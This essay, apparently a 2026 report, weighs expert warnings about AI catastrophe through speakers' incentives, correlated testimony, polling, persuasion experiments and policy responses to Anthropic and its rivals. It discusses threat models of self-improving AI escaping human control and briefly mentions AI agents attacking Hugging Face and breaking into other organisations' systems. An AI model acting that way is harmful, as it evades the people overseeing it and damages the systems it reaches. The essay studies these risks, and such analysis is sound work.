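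Coxon gave up more. He left Anthropic after four months, and none of his shares would vest until six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. He still had a financial stake in AI through his OpenAI equity, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to protect that equity. Mills noted that researchers who had left Google over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested.

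Wilcox mentions reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. If they are accurate, the publicity was less spontaneous than it looked, but Coxon still gave up the shares.

Even so, his resignation probably shouldn't move a reader from 5% to 24%. It is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but people make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs too. The 0.05 in the table is right only if hardly anyone would resign over a mistaken belief.

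Someone is also likely to resign in alarm even if there is no danger. Suppose that AI companies employ 5,000 researchers and that, if there is no danger, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm anyway. The chance that at least one of them does is then more than 99%, and the public would hear about that person and not about the thousands who stayed. Several such resignations would be stronger evidence than one, especially if the people who resigned hadn't influenced each other. Staying quiet is weak evidence against danger. With the table's numbers, the silence of one person who would lose something by speaking lowers the reader's belief from 5% to about 3.7%.

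Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned that pressure to race would lead to cut corners later. This admission weakens his case and counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also makes the rest of his account more believable, because someone inventing a scandal would have little reason to volunteer it.

Hubinger and Marks risked less by agreeing with Coxon, because Anthropic tolerates such statements and makes them itself. Its spokesperson answered Coxon by saying the company had "always been transparent" about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The same warning from a scientist at Nvidia would be more surprising, and therefore better evidence.

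The same reasoning applies to people who deny the danger. Geo.tv reports that Hinton responded to Huang by suggesting that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Huang would probably reject talk of doomsday whether or not it was justified. If the chance of his doing so is 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.95 when it isn't, a reader who thought the danger was 5% likely to be real should lower that estimate only to about 4.7% after hearing his denial.

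LeCun was still at Meta in 2023 when he wrote that AI researchers' most common reaction to "prophecies of doom" was "face palming". Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* noted that Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, while Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had backed it. LeCun has since left Meta without changing his mind, so his views weren't just company policy. But he now has a start-up building an alternative to language models, so he benefits if people think language models are a dead end.

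### Safety groups and researchers

People who work on AI safety also have interests. A researcher with a grant to prevent catastrophe would find it awkward to conclude that no catastrophe is coming, and campaign groups need donors and attention. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, would issue warnings in almost any circumstances, so the fact that it has issued one should barely change our estimate of the risk. The evidence it cites may still be good, but it has an incentive to exaggerate. It titled its account of Anthropic's June report *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, although Anthropic had said only that it would favour a pause if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped too.

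Money is a less convincing explanation for most individual safety researchers' warnings, because many of them could earn more by building AI. Selection matters more. People often choose this career because they are already worried about AI, so we should expect them to be worried later.

Critics also ask who funds the warnings. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at newspapers including the Guardian. Readers are entitled to know this. But organisations that share a donor don't always take the same position. Moskovitz's philanthropy has also given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public attack on Anthropic in November 2026.

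Goldman advises trusting an unbiased expert over a biased one, but this doesn't help much when both are biased. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do when all the experts may have biases or interests that differ from ours, and suspects that this is the usual situation. It certainly is the situation in AI. A reader can look for claims that people accept against their own interests. According to Hong, Huang, the chief supplier of AI chips, called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification. The people he calls irresponsible say the same, so a reader can believe it without deciding whose motives are better.

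### Why do companies warn and keep building?

Anthropic says AI that improves itself could escape human control, and the company is building AI that helps to improve itself. The Mint opinion piece *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* describes Anthropic's reasoning as "unfalsifiable circular logic".

The reasoning is at least consistent, since someone can sincerely believe that a race is terrible and that dropping out would make it worse. In June, Anthropic said that slowing down would be good but could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival will be as responsible.

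Every company can say this about the others, so the argument never gives any of them a reason to stop. The course it supports is also the one that makes them the most money. A company should be especially suspicious of an argument that suits it so well, though that doesn't refute the argument.

An outsider can't learn much from a company that warns about AI while building it, because a sincere company in a race and a cynical one selling its product might both do this. The behaviour also doesn't show that the warning is false.

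Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its November flotation describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The company presented this cycle to investors as a potential competitive advantage, though it has publicly warned that the same feedback loop is dangerous.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the technology it warns about, using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. At least 80 people had signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not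 a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, although the center said only in its own announcement that it "joined" the coalition. The Future of Life Institute publicised and supported the statement, and its co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre both signed.

Some of the charges are well supported. Besides the filing, Mint confirms that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The claim about lobbying is harder for an outsider to judge, because the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is a campaign document and Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic is in a legal battle with the White House over restrictions on military use of its models, so it has been willing to accept conflict with the government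 over at least some of its principles.

The signers disagree about a lot. They include Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement among like-minded people, but only of what they agree on. The statement says that Anthropic warns of losing control, but not that the warning is correct. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could sign it to condemn hypocrisy, so it would be a mistake to count all 80 signers as people who fear self-improving AI. Some signers also have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded its rival xAI and now runs another AI company.

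The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) goes further than the statement. It begins by claiming that "experts agree" that the rush to self-improving AI will rapidly create systems people can't control, but AI Impacts' surveys show no such agreement. It also quotes the statement as calling for curbs on Anthropic's political influence, but those words don't appear in the published version. The Institute should be more careful, since it accuses Anthropic of misleading the public.

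After the flotation, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Six weeks is a real setback in a race this close, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay would be. It would be stronger evidence if it had come before investors put in $81 billion, and if outsiders could tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready. In the same announcement, Amodei said that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

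### Why a thousand signatures aren't a thousand witnesses

Correlated testimony consists of statements by several people that rest on the same sources or on each other. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show why it adds less than independent testimony. Suppose Anna warns of a danger and Ben agrees with her. The likelihood ratio for both statements together is Anna's ratio multiplied by this one:

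(chance that Ben agrees with Anna if the danger is real) / (chance that Ben agrees with Anna if it isn't)

If Ben believes whatever Anna says, the chance that he agrees with her is 1 whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he agrees with her 80% of the time in both cases, because the ratio of the two chances is still 1. If Anna's ratio is 2, a reader who started at 5% should move to 9.5% after hearing from her and stay there after hearing Ben agree.

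Ben's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when Anna is right than when she is wrong. If he would agree 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% when it isn't, the combined ratio is 4, and the reader should move to about 17%. Ben's agreement could add evidence because he gathered his own, like a second eyewitness. It could also do so because he examined Anna's reasons, looked for objections she had missed, and found that those objections failed.

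Coady argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A large following can be evidence in a leader's favor if people choose their leaders carefully and abandon those who talk nonsense. Such care is more plausible among researchers who have worked with Hinton than among people who saw him on television.

Several of the warnings share sources. The September paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, but its main estimates of r come from two other researchers, Ho and Whitfill. If those estimates are wrong, all 22 authors have relied on the same error. Kokotajlo's team moved its forecast to 2027 largely because of METR's report on Anthropic, so someone who cites both the forecast and the report is partly counting the same evidence twice.

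A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose n people estimate something, their errors are typically the same size, and the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all make the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

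With 1,000 people and ρ = 0.1, the result is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10.

| People | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The count can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people sign. At ρ = 0.1, a second thousand signers would raise it from 9.91 to 9.96. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it by 1.

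The formula assumes that everyone gives a numerical estimate and that all the estimates are equally accurate. Signing a letter is a yes-or-no decision, and the people who disagreed aren't on the list, so the "10" is only an illustration. The value of ρ is also a guess, because it measures how much people's errors are shared, and nobody can calculate that for superintelligence without knowing the right answer. Agreement alone doesn't show shared error, since people may agree because they are all right.

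Ten independent opinions would still be worth having, because averaging them cuts the typical error to about a third of one person's. A large survey is also still useful. The answers from the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 wave are good evidence of what researchers think, even if the researchers' errors are so closely related that their answers are much weaker evidence of what will happen.

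Sceptics deserve the same discount. If the errors within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would count as about nine independent forecasters, and so would the superforecasters, since each group had between 80 and 90 members. Their errors were clearly related, because both groups underestimated AI progress on the same questions. If LeCun is wrong that language models can't plan reliably, everyone who relies on his argument is wrong too. Narayanan and Kapoor add more to the sceptics' case than another person relying on LeCun's argument would, because their argument about slow adoption could be right even if his is wrong.

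## Do expert warnings change what the public believes?

Warnings can make people more worried about an AI catastrophe, but the measured effects are small, and most Americans saw a serious threat before the best-known warning appeared. In autumn 2026, almost three quarters of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. People can be concerned without thinking about it every day or being willing to give up much to prevent it.

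### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The 73% in the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, combines two answers. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* reports that 38% of the 1,202 respondents were very concerned about AI's potential threat to humanity's existence, 35% were somewhat concerned and 25% weren't concerned. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 30% could both honestly answer "somewhat concerned", so the poll shows that the worry is widespread but not how likely people think a disaster is.

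Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Most people do worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but they want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

Headlines made the public sound more frightened than poll results suggest. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered what appears to be the same poll, by Politico, but people who see a moderate risk may not be terrified.

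In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Majorities in both parties called the pace too fast, but the share was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%), according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

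In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, two thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The condition about safeguards makes this easy to agree with, and many people would say the same about nuclear power developed without them.

People who share the worries of those warning about AI don't necessarily trust them. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. Many people also distrust politicians on the issue, and Pointer reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI. A person who distrusts Anthropic may still believe its warning, because a dangerous technology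 is more frightening when people they don't trust control it.

### Where the public and the experts differ

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It identified the experts mainly from the programmes of AI conferences.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
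| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

The public is much more worried than experts about jobs and human relationships, and about equally worried about bias and false information. The public was still pessimistic in early 2026, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens. Again, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, this time over ten years, while 42% expected a negative one.

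A German team found a similar gap with a different method. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Across the scenarios, experts rated the outcomes as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups largely agreed about AI making medical diagnoses and about criminals using AI, but they differed widely on AI deciding court cases or making political decisions.

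The experts also gave risks less weight relative to benefits than the public did when judging whether a development was good overall. The two groups could therefore agree on every risk and benefit and still disagree about whether AI was worth having, and technical explanation would not settle that disagreement.

The evidence is mixed on whether the public worries more about AI because it knows less. Brauner and colleagues cite two studies in which people with more technical knowledge trusted AI more, and one in which people who were better educated and knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk.

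The gap probably extends to catastrophic risks. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 US voters about 18 AI risks, ranging from bias to existential threats. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and preferred slower development.

Numerical estimates of the risk of extinction suggest a smaller difference between the public and AI researchers, but they are very unstable. Rethink Priorities (2023), an American research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults that June how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%, compared with the medians of 5% and 10% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts for extinction or disempowerment. But the public's most common answer was about 1%. In April, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal options instead,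 about 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Public opinion can't have changed that much in two months, so the form of the question, and perhaps other differences in wording, produced most of the difference between the results.

The public and the most prominent people warning about AI are both more pessimistic than the average AI expert, but often for different reasons. Someone who fears losing a trucking job and someone who fears an intelligence explosion can both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

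### Did the warnings make people worry?

Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (17 May 2023) reported that most Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction 13 days later, so that statement can't have created the majority. Earlier warnings may have contributed, since the letter calling for a pause appeared in March and Hinton left Google at the start of May.

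Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman, of the University of São Paulo, looked for the origin of public concern about AI in Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that users associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, and that this idea took off at the end of 2014. No AI disaster had happened, and they concluded that experts' public statements had driven the perception of risk. That autumn Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon", and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Neither was an AI researcher, so fame may have mattered more than expertise. Twitter posts also show what people talk about, not necessarily what they believe.

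Rethink Priorities happened to ask about everyday worry before and after the extinction statement. Between mid-April and early June 2023, the share of respondents who didn't worry at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. A random June respondent would be more worried than a random April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. But the June poll began three days after the statement, and many respondents may not have heard of it.

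Longer trends don't follow the warnings closely either. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. The improvement came after the open letters of 2023, which is hard to explain if prominent warnings drive general opinion. But Research!America (2026), which promotes medical research, asked a different question in four polls between August 2023 and January 2026 and found that a growing share called AI a risk rather than a benefit.

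In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the figure was 53%. The increase therefore came before the summer's open letter and resignations, and those events didn't raise the share who expected harm in daily life. They may still have increased fear of extinction, which the question didn't cover.

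Even if public fear of extinction clearly rose in autumn 2026, the rise would be hard to attribute to scientists. In 2014 people had only the experts' word, but by autumn 2026 they had also heard about AI agents attacking Hugging Face and about OpenAI cancelling the release of a model.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the news around it. AI Impacts ran a small one on the American public, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new estimate.

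In the main round, 65% of readers didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average answer rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Of the eleven arguments, readers found the third most compelling to be a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. This suggests that many readers weren't judging the arguments very carefully, or that the ratings were mostly noise.

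Another argument, that experts think extinction is a real possibility, did the worst of all eleven at raising people's estimates. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who worry about AI constantly cite experts in public.

A reader who commented on the results offered a good explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, but the participants' own estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate. If so, people did listen to the experts, who were less alarmed than the participants. However, only about 45 people would have read each argument in the main round, so the ranking is uncertain.

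Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first round, AI Impacts printed them below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The same warning may therefore affect people very differently in a debate than in a speech.

An hour of discussion can change people's beliefs more than reading a paragraph can, at least when the audience wants to hear it. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on why superintelligence could kill everyone. He then answered objections from a Harvard physicist and questions from the audience. Among 89 people surveyed before and after, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

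| Previous familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew little about the subject changed their views most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The 20% in the expert row is only two people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and his co-author Greg Kestin, the physicist who questioned him, acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The warnings that Field gave AI experts to read had little effect, even though one was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard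 AI textbook.

Researchers would have to give people the same words from different speakers to learn whether an expert's name makes a warning more persuasive. AI Impacts varied the argument, and the Harvard event had one main speaker, so we can't tell from either.

Climate researchers have tested whether telling people that scientists agree changes their beliefs. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told participants that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The experiment had 10,527 participants. The message corrected their beliefs about what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It increased their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by 0.05, and it didn't directly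 increase support for public action.

Scientists who warn about AI would probably find this even harder, because they have no 97% consensus to cite. They could accurately say that about half of surveyed AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Many members of the public already give a similar estimate, so the message might reassure as many people as it alarms.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

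Some researchers object that extinction warnings harm the public even if they persuade it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues that such warnings take attention away from surveillance, disinformation, job losses and biased decisions. Three of the four belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the fourth is a vice president at Google.

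They argue that if extinction becomes a global priority, other problems must get less attention and money. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have only so much money, and academics can study only so many problems. Public attention also tends to gather on one issue, because people copy each other's choice of what to worry about. They support some research on extinction by a rogue superintelligence, but they think it is very unlikely and so consider making it a global priority a bad trade.

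Public attention is limited, but attention to extinction doesn't necessarily reduce attention to other AI problems, such as bias. It might come at the expense of celebrity news instead, or make people more interested in everything about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry.

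Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

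The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, this increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from the immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

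One result did suggest that the headlines distract readers. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, and found no significant change. If the headlines do distract readers, the effect is too small or too unreliable to appear consistently.

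In the third experiment, people in every group, including those who read five headlines about doom, thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones. This is good evidence against the idea that readers forget about bias or job losses when they read about extinction. But participants answered right after reading, and years of such coverage could have effects that one session doesn't.

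Richards and colleagues were at least as worried about the effect on regulators, funders and other researchers, which experiments on newspaper readers cannot test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, also distinguishes effects on the public from effects on these groups. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

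The early evidence from governments was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with privacy, bias and workers as well as dangerous models. The British government's AI safety summit a few days later focused on extreme risks, though its organisers said other bodies were already handling other risks.

Richards and colleagues make a stronger point about conflicting rules. A law against releasing powerful models openly might reduce the danger of losing control, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. Legislators would face this trade-off even if they had unlimited attention.

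### Agreeing, worrying and paying

In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed, but 68% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Many people evidently agreed with the statement without worrying much about AI day to day.

People also tend to worry more about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better decision-making, asked participants about 16 concerns over AI. About 44% of them were more concerned about society, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. The average difference was about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5.

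*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. An expert who wants public pressure for AI safety rules might therefore achieve more by talking about children than about superintelligence, but that wouldn't tell people what the expert fears most.

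Polls are least informative about what people would give up for AI safety. The September Quinnipiac question came closest to measuring this because it mentioned a tradeoff. According to Cumhuriyet, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. But slower development is easy to accept for the majority who already think AI is moving too fast. The question didn't mention higher prices, smaller pensions or a five-year delay in a medical treatment.

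In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, people could rate as many goals important as they liked. Most wanted human control of AI and economic growth, and slightly under half rated competing with China highly important. Politicians can't always achieve all of these goals. A poll that forced people to choose between them would better measure how much risk they find acceptable.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's March release reported that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it fell. They aren't necessarily being inconsistent, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool without delaying superintelligence. For the same reason, the growing use of AI doesn't show that people would oppose a slowdown that applied to everyone.

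## How have governments, companies and the press responded to the warnings?

Governments have mostly responded to the warnings with meetings, new institutes and voluntary agreements. Companies have promised more safety work and, recently, slower development, but they keep releasing more capable models. By early December 2026 the US Congress had passed no law limiting superintelligence. The response was stronger in 2026 than in 2023, but scientists' warnings weren't the only reason, because AI agents had also broken into other organisations' systems by then.

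### What followed the open letters of 2023

On 4 May 2023, six weeks after the letter calling for a pause, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Officials expected a frank discussion of near-term and long-term risks, according to an Associated Press story carried by TRT World. Hinton's departure from Google had been public for only three days, so it probably wasn't the reason for the meeting.

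In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. That month, in written testimony to the Senate, Amodei (2023) urged lawmakers to set policy for the AI that would exist in two or three years, because the technology was moving fast.

In October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. At the British summit at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the US each founded an AI safety institute to test advanced models.

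Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to work with AI companies.

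The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the warnings of 2023 didn't prompt it, though they may have sped up the negotiations.

### July to December 2026

In the letter of 28 July, staff at AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI research, and two of the signers' employers endorsed it that day. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI wrote that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. Google was more guarded, saying only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

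Most of the political response came in September. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Because the second could break competition law, Amodei wanted the US government to consider waivers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

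Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Dina reported that Huang was not persuaded and told Ezra Klein that nobody was pushing AI companies to ship untested products. Huang added that if they really couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

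Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held a private briefing for senators on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the announced speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Asked afterwards how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

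Trump had rejected new AI guardrails by 14 September. Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

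The next day Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and that it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council the same day. The headline of Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described technology executives as urging the UN to act.

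On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Amodei, Altman and Huang. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about having internal and external auditors assess safety. Even Huang, a leading critic of the warnings, had already backed outside auditors. But the accord leaves open the possibility of regulation, so Trump had moved some way in two weeks.

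Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Because the poll combined the two subjects, it may have counted people who were angry about their electricity bills but had never thought about superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centre costs, and no bill about superintelligence had got that far.

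On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for a federal law. The law would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Lotz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* reports that Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days.

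Critics objected to the proposal and to Anthropic's record. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in extreme cases. If Bullock is right, Anthropic lobbied for much weaker rules than Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a month later. Congress can test Amodei's sincerity by writing the law he describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

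Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stopped releasing advanced models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released two in November and that someone has sued five AI companies to halt development altogether.

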